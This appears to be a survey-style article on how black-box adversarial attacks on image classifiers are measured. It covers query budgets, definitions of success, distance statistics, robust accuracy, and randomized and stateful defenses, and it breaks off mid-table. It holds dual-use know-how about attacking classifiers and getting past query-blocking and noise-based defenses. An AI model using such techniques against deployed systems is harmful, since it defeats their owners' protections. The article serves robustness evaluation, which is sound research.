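In *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes*, Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) studied budgets of up to 1,000 queries. They argued that a real attacker is extremely unlikely to have unlimited access to a model, yet earlier papers typically allowed 10,000 or 100,000 queries. Their attack uses only the predicted label. It relies on Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the answers so far and uses it to choose the next query. Bayesian optimization works poorly when there are many values to adjust, so on ResNet-50 the attack searches over 972 numbers and expands them into a change to all 150,528 pixel values.

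With these small budgets, Shukla and colleagues report success rates 2 to 10 times those of earlier attacks, but the budget favors their method. They note that HopSkipJumpAttack, a leading rival, needs more than 10,000 queries to find small changes, so a 1,000-query limit stops it well before that point. Their result is useful to an attacker limited to 1,000 queries, but only a longer curve could show whether the rivals catch up.

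An attack designed for small query budgets doesn't always perform best at them. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with BayesAttack, a score-based attack that uses Bayesian optimization. Within the first 200 queries, Square Attack's success rate was about 20% higher on every model. However, the BayesAttack curve came from other researchers, who used a different sample of images. The paper gives the size of that sample as 500 images in one place and 10,000 in another.

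Harder tasks tend to have larger budgets, as the table shows. The last column is the price of a run that uses the whole budget, at Google's 2019 rate of $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

| Budget per image | Experiment | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Label-only attacks (Shukla and colleagues); defense tests in 2026 (Javeri and colleagues) | $1.50 |
| 2,000 | Untargeted attacks on ImageNet (Li and colleagues) | $3.00 |
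| 2,500 | Defense tests in 2026 (Fu and colleagues) | $3.75 |
| 10,000 | Untargeted attacks on ImageNet (Andriushchenko and colleagues); untargeted decision-based attacks (*BlackboxBench*) | $15 |
| 20,000 | Parsimonious against a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks | $30 |
| 60,000 | Targeted ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | $90 |
| 100,000 | Targeted ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | $150 |

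The computation and money needed to run experiments also influence these choices. Andriushchenko and colleagues used the lower limit of 60,000 queries, and only 200 images, for targeted ℓ2 attacks because the low success rate meant the test needed a lot of computation. Square Attack failed on 67 of those images, and those failures alone used about four million queries. When Guo and colleagues attacked Google's service, they left out most rival attacks because some would have cost up to $150 per image. Instead, they compared SimBA with one label-only attack on 50 images. After 5,000 queries, or $7.50 per image, SimBA had a success rate of 70% and the label-only attack 25%.

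A limit of 10,000 can refer to steps or queries. Guo and colleagues limited their untargeted attacks to 10,000 steps, and each step can take two queries, so a run could use up to 20,000 queries. Some images on Inception v3 needed more than 10,000 queries, and an experiment with the usual 10,000-query cap would have counted those as failures.

If the price or rate limit for queries is known, it determines which budget to quote. Otherwise, quoting a single budget is risky. Good untargeted attacks on ordinary ImageNet models are hard to tell apart at 10,000 queries, and many targeted attacks need more than that. Bandits, for example, had a median of 18,053 queries in the targeted ℓ∞ test, so it succeeded on fewer than half of the images within 10,000. Success rates at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries would cover most untargeted comparisons, and a targeted test could add 100,000. Experimenters should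 fix these budgets before seeing the curves, to avoid picking one where a favoured attack leads.

### Attacks tuned to their budget

When an attack is run with a budget of 10,000 queries, the curve's value at 1,000 is the success rate from stopping that run early. The same attack set up with a budget of 1,000 may have a different success rate, because some attacks plan their search around the budget.

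Square Attack, one of these, begins with large squares and shrinks them as the run continues. With a budget of 10,000, it halves the share of pixels it changes after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. It rescales this schedule in proportion for any other budget, so with a budget of 1,000 the halvings come after 1, 5, 20, 100, 200, 400, 600 and 800 steps.

By step 900, the longer run has halved the share of pixels being changed three times and the shorter run eight times. Under the ℓ∞ norm, both start at 5%. On an image 224 pixels wide, the longer run is then trying squares about 18 pixels across and the shorter run squares of 3, so the two runs search quite differently at the same query count.

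How much the schedule matters depends on the model. On ResNet-50, Andriushchenko and colleagues varied the initial share from 1.25% to 40%, and the attack still solved every image within 10,000 queries, with a median below 20. Most of those runs end before the later halvings. The average varied more, from 73 queries with the recommended setting to just under 140 at worst. The schedule is more likely to affect the success rate on a model where many runs last thousands of queries.

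SimBA-DCT has no such schedule, but its step size has a similar effect. With the usual step of 0.2, it reaches the ℓ2 limit after roughly 900 queries, so its curve levels off early in the 10,000-query comparison. For the targeted test with 60,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues searched for a better value and chose 0.03, which allows about 27,800 steps, or 40,000 queries, before the attack reaches the limit. With that step, SimBA-DCT failed on 25.5% of images, compared with 33.5% for Square Attack.

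The plateau in the untargeted comparison is therefore partly due to settings that suit a smaller budget. With 10,000 queries available, a step of about 0.06 would spread SimBA-DCT's changes over the whole run. The curve would probably also rise more slowly at first, because each step would change the image less.

For attacks on surrogate models, *BlackboxBench* uses the term "query number budget" for the number of steps on the attacker's local model, which involve no queries to the target. Several attacks that build up momentum from earlier steps do best with 10 steps, the number their designers recommended, and get worse with more. Their curves can fall because each point is a separate test of the final image, whereas a query-based attack stops once it succeeds and keeps that success. When the benchmark's researchers ran some of these attacks for 50 steps with smaller step sizes, the success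 rate was about the same as at 10 steps or higher.

An experimenter who wants to report Square Attack's success rate at both 1,000 and 10,000 queries should therefore run it twice, once configured for each budget. A paper with only the longer run can still report the success rate at 1,000 if it states that the attack was configured for 10,000.

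## How is cost reported when the attack starts from success and only the distance shrinks?

Drawing a success-versus-queries curve requires knowing the query at which each run first found a misclassified image within ε of the original. Many decision-based attacks have no obvious moment of this kind, because they start from an image that the model already misclassifies and use their queries to move it closer to the original. If success means only misclassification, every run has succeeded before the search begins. These attacks differ in how close they get to the original, and how quickly.

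### How these attacks use their queries

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced an early example, Boundary Attack, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. An untargeted run draws random-noise images until the model labels one differently from the original image. A targeted run starts from any image that the model assigns to the target class. The attack then repeats two small moves, a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original constant and a step straight towards the original. It keeps the new image only if the model still misclassifies it. The image therefore moves along the decision boundary between adversarial and non-adversarial images and gradually approaches the original.

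A run ends when its steps towards the original image have shrunk close to zero. If the experimenter stops it earlier, the image is still misclassified but more visibly altered.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, tried to learn more from each query. Each round of their attack has three steps:

1. A binary search between the current image and the original finds a point close to the boundary.
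2. The attack queries small random changes around that point and uses the labels to estimate which direction leads deeper into the misclassified region.
3. It moves in that direction, halving the step until the model misclassifies the result. The next binary search then starts from there.

The second step uses about 100√t queries in round t, so later rounds use more queries. The binary search adds about 26 queries per round on an ImageNet image under the ℓ2 norm. At these rates, 1,000 queries allow about five rounds, and 25,000 allow about fifty.

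### What the original papers measured

Brendel and colleagues let Boundary Attack run until it converged. They scored each attack by the median, over all test images, of the squared ℓ2 distance divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means smaller changes to the images. On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack scored 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ using only the model's labels, while a well-known white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner scored 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ with full access to the model.

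That score doesn't include the number of queries, which Brendel and colleagues reported separately. On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack averaged about 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images. They also said the attack needs far fewer queries if the attacker only wants a change that people can't see, and they plotted distance against queries for 12 images to show this.

Chen and colleagues instead measured the median distance after fixed numbers of queries. The table gives their results for untargeted ℓ2 attacks on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet images. OPT, another label-only attack, searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest.

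| Attack | Median distance at 1,000 queries | At 5,000 | At 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJumpAttack is closest to the original at all three budgets, but the order of the other two attacks depends on the budget. At 5,000 queries, OPT's distance from the original is less than half of Boundary Attack's, but at 20,000, Boundary Attack's distance is about half of OPT's.

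The converged score for Boundary Attack corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.12 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, less than a twentieth of the 2.71 that Chen and colleagues measured at 20,000 queries. The two experiments used different images, but so large a gap suggests that the converged distance is a poor guide to the distance an attacker can reach with 20,000 queries.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the success rate against the distance limit at a fixed number of queries. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack brought roughly 70% of images within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 using 1,000 queries. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries, 20 times as many, to reach the same success rate at the same distance limit.

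A third approach is to report how many queries the attack needs to reach a given distance. Chen and colleagues used the distances achieved by white-box attacks as targets. In their targeted tests on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match the Carlini and Wagner attack's average ℓ2 distance of 0.33. Their tables give medians, however. If they compared HopSkipJumpAttack's median with the Carlini and Wagner average, the comparison probably favored HopSkipJumpAttack, because a few images with large distances could make an attack's average much higher than its median.

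### Success depends on both queries and distance

These measures can all come from the same data. For each input i, let Dᵢ(b) be the distance from the original to the closest misclassified image found in the first b queries. This distance can only fall or stay the same as b grows. Then define

S(b, ε) = share of attacked inputs with Dᵢ(b) ≤ ε.

On a three-dimensional plot with queries along one axis and the distance limit along another, S is a surface that never falls as either increases. The usual statistics describe different parts of it:

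| Reported statistic | Part of the surface |
|---|---|
| Success rate within ε at budget B | The single point S(B, ε) |
| Success-versus-queries curve | ε stays fixed and b varies |
| Success-versus-distance curve | b stays fixed and ε varies |
| Median distance after b queries | The ε at which S reaches 50%, for that b |
| Median queries to get within ε | The b at which S reaches 50%, for that ε |
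| Median distance after convergence | The median distance once more queries no longer reduce it |

A plot of median distance against queries is therefore the contour line where the success rate S equals 50%. Chen and colleagues added error bars at the first and third quartiles, which trace the contours for 25% and 75%.

An invented example shows how these statistics can disagree. One attack runs on five inputs, and the experimenter records the distance at three points in each run.

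| Input | Distance at 1,000 queries | At 5,000 | At 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 30 | 12 | 9 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 9 |
| **Median distance** | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| **Success within ε = 5** | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **Success within ε = 10** | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, the median distance falls by 60%, from 20 to 8. The success rate at ε = 5 stays at 40%, because the third input gets much closer to the original but is still more than 5 away. An attacker who needs a change no larger than 5 gets no more successes from the additional 4,000 queries per image.

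Between 5,000 and 20,000 queries, by contrast, the median stays at 8 while success within ε = 10 rises from 60% to 100%. The improvement is on inputs 4 and 5, whose distances stay above the median.

The median distance gives some information about the success rate at a fixed distance limit ε. If the median after b queries is at most ε, the attack has succeeded on at least half of the inputs. If the median is larger, the attack has succeeded on at most half.

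This lets a reader turn a table of distances into a rough table of query counts. In the results from Chen and colleagues above, HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance is 9.75 at 1,000 queries and 2.30 at 5,000, so the median number of queries needed to reach the common ℓ2 limit of 5 must be between 1,000 and 5,000. It is between 5,000 and 20,000 for Boundary Attack, and more than 20,000 for OPT. A table with more budgets would narrow these ranges.

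### Three conditions for success

The word "success" in a published table can refer to very different parts of the surface. Mahmood and colleagues (2021), in *Back in Black*, surveyed 20 black-box attacks and asked which of three conditions each paper required for success:

- The model misclassifies the altered image.
- The attack stays within a query limit.
- The altered image is within a distance limit.

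They record each answer as 1 or 0. Here is how many of the 20 papers they assign to each combination:

| Misclassification | Query limit | Distance limit | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 9 |
| Yes | No | No | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 |

Their main example compares two score-based attacks on Inception v3: ZO-ADMM, with a reported success rate of 100%, and Square Attack, with 92.2%. These rates can't show which attack is stronger, because ZO-ADMM's rate counts any misclassified image, however large the change, while Square Attack's counts only misclassified images whose change is within an ℓ2 distance of 5. Without that limit, Square Attack's success rate could only be the same or higher.

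Some details of the example are wrong. Mahmood and colleagues give ZO-ADMM's success rate as 100% in the text but 98% in their table of results. Square Attack's published failure rate of 7.1% implies a success rate of 92.9%, not 92.2%. Mahmood and colleagues also list Square Attack and PPBA as having no query limit, but Andriushchenko and colleagues limited Square Attack to 10,000 queries per image, and PPBA had a limit of 2,000. The query limit makes Square Attack's definition of success even stricter than ZO-ADMM's, which strengthens Mahmood and colleagues' point.

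Two papers can meet the same three conditions and still not be comparable, because their limits may differ. Their average query counts may also cover different sets of runs. For ℓ2 attacks on ResNet-50, *Back in Black* lists an average of 668 queries for PPBA and 616 for Square Attack. PPBA's average includes failed runs, each counted as 2,000 queries, while Square Attack's covers only successful runs. Over successful runs only, PPBA's average is 430.

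Mahmood and colleagues also criticize papers that report only a median distance, because it doesn't show what share of the images the model misclassifies or how large the average change is. For Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack, the share is 100% by design, provided the attack finds a starting image. The objection about the average applies to any attack. In the five-input example, the average distance falls from 10 to 5.8 between 5,000 and 20,000 queries while the median stays the same.

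### ADBA and the return to a fixed limit

Wang and colleagues use all three conditions for their ADBA attack (preprint 2024, AAAI 2025). They test 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images per model, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. ADBA starts with the largest possible change, 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and stops once the change is 0.05 or less.

An attack that starts from success can therefore have failed runs, and its results can go in the same kind of table as a score-based attack's. These are the results for ResNet-50. Sign-OPT is a later version of OPT, and ADBA-md is the refined version of ADBA. The final column uses the earlier formula, counting each failed run as 10,000 queries.

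| Attack | Success rate | Success-only median | Success-only mean | Failure-charged mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9.2% | 1,387 | 2,097 | 9,273 |
| Sign-OPT | 22.5% | 1,727 | 3,042 | 8,435 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 12.7% | 401 | 1,220 | 8,885 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 721 | 1,244 | 1,349 |
| ADBA | 99.1% | 332 | 794 | 877 |
| ADBA-md | 99.5% | 273 | 686 | 732 |

HopSkipJumpAttack has a lower median query count than RayS and a slightly lower mean, but it succeeded on only 127 images, compared with 988 for RayS. Its lower figures reflect the same selection effect, which disappears when the mean includes failed runs.

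Counting successes at a fixed limit also leaves out how close the failed runs came. Each of HopSkipJumpAttack's 873 failed runs ended with a misclassified image at a known distance from the original, but the table would be the same whether those distances were 0.051 or 0.5. Reporting the median final distance of the failed runs would show the difference.

HopSkipJumpAttack's success rate here is much lower than its original results suggest. Chen and colleagues found a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of their images were within 0.05 by then. Wang and colleagues report only 12.7% within 0.05 after up to 10,000 queries. The two tests must have differed in their images, model weights or attack settings. HopSkipJumpAttack has separate versions for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and using the ℓ2 version in an ℓ∞ test could have lowered its success rate.

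The choice of convention can also influence how researchers design attacks. Wang and colleagues point out that the boundary is usually much farther away than 0.05 early in a run, so ADBA stores only an upper bound on the distance in its current best direction. This works well when the goal is to get below a fixed limit. If a benchmark scored attacks by median distance instead, ADBA would either get a worse score than the true distance would give it or need more queries to measure that distance precisely.

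### Is a fixed ε arbitrary?

One objection to a fixed limit is that 0.05 is arbitrary. An attack that reaches a distance of 0.051 on every image has a success rate of zero and one that reaches 0.049 has a success rate of 100%, although people would be unlikely to see any difference between the two sets of images. Suitable limits also depend on the data. Mahmood and colleagues note that experiments on handwritten digits often allow an ℓ∞ change of 0.2 or 0.3, probably because people can still read the digits after such changes.

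Reporting the median distance avoids choosing a distance limit ε, but the experimenter still has to choose the number of queries, and the median describes only the middle of the distribution. An attacker usually has some limit in mind, such as the largest change that a human reviewer would miss. For that attacker, the success rate at that limit is more useful than the median distance, even if the exact limit is uncertain.

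Researchers can deal with this uncertainty by reporting several limits, as Shukla and colleagues did for untargeted ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1,000 queries. The table shows success rates on ResNet-50 for their Bayes attack and three competing attacks.

| Attack | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 8.5% | 15.4% | 27.0% |
| OPT | 7.6% | 15.8% | 32.5% |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 7.0% | 14.8% | 28.4% |
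| Bayes attack | 20.1% | 37.2% | 66.7% |

The Bayes attack leads at every limit ε, but the order of the other three attacks depends on the limit. Boundary Attack is ahead of both OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack at ε = 5 but behind both at ε = 20. The differences at ε = 5 may be due to chance, since one percentage point is at most ten images, but OPT's 5.6-point lead over Boundary Attack at ε = 20 is more substantial.

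The average number of queries over successful runs would have hidden most of the effect of changing ε. For HopSkipJumpAttack, this average fell only from 904 to 877 as ε rose from 5 to 20, while the success rate quadrupled.

These success rates also conflict with the original results for HopSkipJumpAttack. Chen and colleagues reported a median ℓ2 distance of 9.75 at 1,000 queries, so at least half of their images were within a distance of 10, but Shukla and colleagues found that only 14.8% were. Reporting several limits therefore doesn't help much if researchers run a rival attack with poor settings or on a different set of images.

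When an attack gradually reduces the distance, experimenters can report results for several distance limits with few or no extra queries. If they record each improvement in distance and the query at which it occurred, a single run gives the result for every limit it passes. ADBA's search involves no randomness and uses ε only to decide when to stop, so a run that continues to 0.01 makes the same queries on its way to 0.05 as a run that stops there. An experimenter can stop each run at the smallest limit of interest and use the same records to calculate success rates for all the larger ones.

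This doesn't work for the Bayes attack or Square Attack, which keep every change within ε and search for one that makes the model misclassify the input. Their choice of queries depends on ε, so each value of ε needs a separate set of runs.

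## How can a report separate a robust model from a weak attack?

If an attack fools a model after 900 queries, then 900 queries are enough to find an adversarial example, but a better attack might need only ten. A measured query count is therefore an upper bound on the number of queries needed to fool the model. A failed run proves even less, since it shows only that one attack found no adversarial example within one budget.

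Robust accuracy has the same limitation. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that attacks can give only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more images. Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound, but in 2019 they covered only small changes to ImageNet photographs. A high query count or a low success rate may therefore mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

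### One model, four robust accuracies

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran four score-based attacks on one classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier was trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, but the attacks used ℓ2 changes, with 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the classifier's robust accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
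| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At ε = 2.5, the model would appear very robust in a paper that used only SignHunter, but would appear to have almost no robustness in one that used only Square Attack. Square Attack's figure is closer to the truth. Each of its successes is a real adversarial example, so the model's true robust accuracy on these images can't be higher than 2.4%.

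SignHunter does badly because it changes every pixel by the same amount. A digit image has 784 pixels, so an ℓ2 limit of 2.5 allows a change of only 2.5 / √784 = 0.09 per pixel. The usual ℓ∞ test of this network allows 0.3, and even then the network kept 88.25% accuracy against Square Attack. Under the ℓ2 norm, Square Attack makes large changes to small regions, which the network wasn't trained to resist. Poor settings probably don't explain why SimBA and Bandits are weak, since the researchers tried a range of settings for both.

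The SignHunter row on its own suggests a weak attack, because raising ε by half, from 2.0 to 3.0, lowers robust accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against ε until it reaches 100%. Any working attack should eventually get there, if only by replacing the image with one from another class. For handwritten digits, the median ℓ2 distance to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so an attack that still fails on most digits at ε = 9 is too weak.

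### Adding a white-box attack to the table

Another safeguard is a white-box attack on the same images. A common choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that increases the model's error while keeping the total change within ε. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* reports results for PGD, and the next table compares them with those for NES, the weakest untargeted black-box attack in that paper. The last column is the difference between the two success rates.

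| Model | ε (ℓ∞) | NES success | PGD success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist attacks | 8/255 | 29.5% | 47.2% | 17.7 points |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.01 | 48.2% | 99.5% | 51.3 points |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.03 | 74.8% | 99.9% | 25.1 points |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 0.05 | 80.3% | 99.9% | 19.6 points |

The difference is the minimum share of images with an adversarial example that NES missed. On ImageNet at ε = 0.01, NES failed on 51.8% of the images, and at least 51.3% of all images had an adversarial example that it missed. Almost all of its failures were therefore due to the attack or its budget. On the CIFAR-10 model, NES failed on 70.5% of the images, but PGD also failed on 52.8%, so many of the NES failures may be due to the model's robustness.

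PGD can also miss adversarial examples. The *Parsimonious* paper calls its PGD results an upper bound, but on CIFAR-10 its own black-box attack succeeded on 48.0% of the images, slightly more than PGD's 47.2%. PGD took only 20 steps in that test. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks at this limit generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. They suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise.

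PGD overestimated robust accuracy by much more on the digit classifier in the previous table. At ε = 2.5, the network's robust accuracy under PGD was 69.2% with one random starting point per image, 51.3% with ten and 36.0% with 100, compared with 2.4% under Square Attack. The cause was gradient masking, meaning that the model's gradients are a poor guide to its adversarial examples. A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is strong evidence of gradient masking, because the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.

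The *Parsimonious* tables list PGD's 20 steps in the column for average queries. Each step uses a gradient that a black-box attacker can't see, so readers can compare this white-box attack with the black-box attacks on success rate but not on query count.

A white-box success also doesn't show that a black-box attacker could find the same example in a reasonable number of queries. A defense can leave every adversarial example in place and still make the search harder, as the score-distorting defense of Fu and colleagues does. Its designers can fairly claim that attacks need more queries, but they have to test that claim with attacks suited to the defense. Carlini and colleagues recommend running at least one attack that uses only labels, and distorted scores don't affect such an attack.

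### Combining several attacks image by image

When experimenters use several attacks, they can count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-input minimum. In symbols, let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

robust accuracy = mean over images x of (minimum over attacks a of f(a(x))).

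The lowest robust accuracy in a table can be higher than the robust accuracy calculated from the per-input minimum. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the images, the lowest figure in the table is 50%, but the per-input minimum gives zero. Carlini and colleagues say the two results are often very close in practice.

The minimum is especially useful for comparing models. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Clean Logit Pairing and Logit Squeezing, two training methods meant to make a digit classifier robust, under the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 0.3. The table gives robust accuracy.

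| Attack | Clean Logit Pairing | Logit Squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 62.4% | 70.6% |
| PGD, 10,000 restarts | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Bandits | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| SignHunter | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Square Attack | 6.1% | 2.6% |

Robust accuracy is at most 2.6% for Logit Squeezing and at most 4.1% for Clean Logit Pairing, even though Logit Squeezing looks more robust in every row except the last. Which model is more robust depends on how much the attacks' successes overlap, so we need results for each image to tell.

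The same method works for query counts. Suppose attack X needs 100 queries on odd-numbered images and fails on even-numbered ones after 10,000, while attack Y does the opposite. Each attack alone has a success rate of 50% and a mean of 5,050 queries, counting each failure as 10,000 queries. Taking the smaller of the two counts for each image gives 100 queries on every image and no failures.

An attacker who doesn't know which attack suits an image can't quite reach that figure, but can come close by alternating queries between X and Y, which takes at most 200 queries per image. Alternating among k attacks takes at most k times the smallest count. A paper that reports per-input minimum counts should therefore state k and count failed runs as using all k budgets.

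Results for each image also show whether the same images are hard for different attacks. *BlackboxBench* finds that images far from the model's decision boundary take more queries with a variety of attacks. If several unrelated attacks all need many queries on an image, the difficulty probably comes from the model. If one attack fails where the others succeed with few queries, the difficulty comes from that attack.

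### Why query counts over successes can't rank models

In the *Parsimonious* experiments, NES succeeds on 29.5% of images against the CIFAR-10 model that resists attacks and 80.3% against the ordinary ImageNet model at ε = 0.05. Its median query count over successful attacks is 900 in both cases, so the median alone would make the two models look equally hard to fool.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the CIFAR-10 test allowed 20,000 queries instead of 10,000 and used a smaller ε of 8/255, or about 0.031. The ImageNet test at ε = 0.03 is a closer match. NES's median there is 1,200 queries, so the ordinary model now looks harder to fool than the specially trained one, although NES succeeds on 74.8% of the ordinary model's images. The different budgets don't explain this, because a larger budget can't lower an attack's success-only median.

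The median over all images avoids the problem. It is above 20,000 queries for the CIFAR-10 model and below 10,000 for the ImageNet model at both limits.

The exact tie at 900 is partly a coincidence, because NES makes its queries in batches and so its query counts can take only certain values. The researchers tried batches of 50, 100 and 200 when tuning NES.

### Images that the model already gets wrong

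Attack success rates leave out a model's ordinary errors, while robust accuracy includes them:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate),

where clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model classifies correctly. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 55% | 42.75% |
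| Second | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The second model has the lower attack success rate, but the first gives more correct answers with and without an attack. The first is therefore the better choice, unless it has some other disadvantage.

Ordinary errors can also make the second model look better than it is. The images that a model misclassifies without any attack probably include many that would otherwise have been easy to attack, so removing them leaves a harder set. To compare query counts between models, an experimenter can use only images that both models classify correctly, and report each model's clean accuracy separately.

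Leaving misclassified images in the test causes a different error. Suppose an attack on the second model runs on 1,000 images, 200 of which the model already misclassifies. The attack fools the model on 400 of the other 800, using an average of 1,000 queries each. If the software records the 200 as successes after zero queries, the success rate rises from 50% to 60% and the success-only mean falls from 1,000 to 667.

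The error that Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected in the Bandits code was in how it selected images to attack. The code checked which images the model classified correctly without first standardizing them (rescaling their pixel values as in the model's training), so the attack ran on the wrong set of images. With the correction, the failure rate on VGG-16-BN under the ℓ∞ norm was 2.0%, compared with the published 8.4%.

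### Models that answer at random

Some defenses add random noise to each input or output, so the same image can get different labels on different queries. This can produce false successes. Suppose a model misclassifies an image by chance on 0.1% of queries, independently each time, and an attack stops at the first wrong label. The chance of at least one wrong label within 10,000 queries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

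Even if the attack's changes had no effect, a paper would report unremarkable figures, with a success rate of almost 100%, a mean of about 1,000 queries and a median of 693.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) treat these chance errors as a real weakness, because an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly and needs only one wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p on each query, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ, which falls towards zero as N grows. Repeating a query doesn't help the attacker if the model always gives the same answer.

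They tested the idea on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over their labels. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they classified 100,000 noisy copies, divided them into groups and counted how often a group's vote was wrong. With repeated attempts, the random version was less accurate than one that used the same noise every time, even with the 100 copies per vote that the defense's designers used.

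Whether a chance error counts as a success depends on the attacker's goal. One wrong answer is enough to get a single file past a filter, but it doesn't help an attacker who needs an altered image that fools the model reliably. Experimenters can measure how often chance alone fools the model by resubmitting the unaltered image as many times as the attack queries the model. Only successes beyond that baseline are due to the attack's changes.

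To get reliable adversarial examples, the experimenter has to retest each success with fresh randomness. Carlini and colleagues recommend examples that are "consistently adversarial over a moderate number of randomness choices", but don't say how many. The table shows how much a simple retest rule reduces the chance of a false success within 10,000 queries, assuming that the attack continues whenever a retest gives the correct label and that retests don't count toward the budget.

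| Rule for counting a success | Chance errors on 0.1% of queries | Chance errors on 1% of queries |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong label | 99.995% | nearly 100% |
| Wrong again on one retest | 1% | 63% |
| Wrong again on two retests | 0.001% | 1% |

The right number of retests depends on how often the model errs by chance, so the experimenter should measure that rate first. The query that first produced the wrong label should not count as a retest, since the attack stopped there because the label was wrong.

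An altered image may fool the model on only some queries, say 30%. It would pass a check that requires wrong answers on both of two retests 9% of the time, but would almost never pass one that requires wrong answers on most of 100 retests. A paper should give the number of retests, the share that must be wrong, and what happens to a run that fails the check. It should also say whether retests count as queries. They should count if the attack uses the results to decide whether to continue, since a real attacker would have to make those queries too.

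Randomness can also cause the opposite error by making an attack fail on a model that has plenty of adversarial examples. Noise can hide the small score changes that a score-based attack relies on. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that randomized models were the most common reason gradient-free attacks failed.

*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) reports that adding noise with a variance of 0.0001 to a model's outputs was effective against two black-box attacks, with no loss of model performance. In tests with a white-box attack, *Output Randomization* (2021) found that an attacker could overcome this kind of defense by averaging a small number of samples (it tested 10, 50 and 100). For noise with a variance of 0.0001, averaging 100 outputs reduces the standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.001. A black-box attacker can also average outputs, but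 each one takes another query, so the defense may force an attacker to use many times more queries without making the model more robust. An experiment can't measure that increase if none of its attacks use averaging.

Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the randomness at one value first. If the attack still fails, it probably isn't working. Once it succeeds, the experimenter can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate fall.

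Lucas and colleagues ran a similar test on DiffPure, a defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Under a white-box attack, robust accuracy was 67% when the noise was always the same, 83% when it alternated between two patterns, and 88% in the original random version. Alternating between three patterns matched the original. Most of the measured robustness therefore doesn't depend on unpredictable noise. That robustness could still reflect a weak attack, since the attack failed on most images even with fixed noise.

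A stronger white-box test of this defense takes a lot of computation. *ADBM* (2024) used 200 attack steps, with 20 random samples per step. For the original DiffPure with 100 denoising steps, this requires 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 uses of the denoising network per image. *ADBM* argues that the computation is worthwhile because an unreliable test could create a false sense of security.

### Defenses that block queries

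A stateful defense records past queries and flags new ones that look like part of an attack. It may refuse to answer a flagged query, or return an old answer that gives the attacker no new information. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026), Ali, Azad and colleagues re-evaluated three such defenses whose designers had claimed that an earlier attack had a 0% success rate against them.

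One of the three, AdvQDet, returns the stored prediction for the most similar earlier query. Ali and colleagues attacked it on 200 ImageNet images with a new attack designed to avoid detection. Each run used 700 queries. After each run, they attacked the remaining images again with a different random seed, raising ε when progress stalled. The last column is the number of runs multiplied by 700.

| Runs per image | ε (ℓ∞) | Images fooled so far | Maximum queries per image |
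|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21.0% | 700 |
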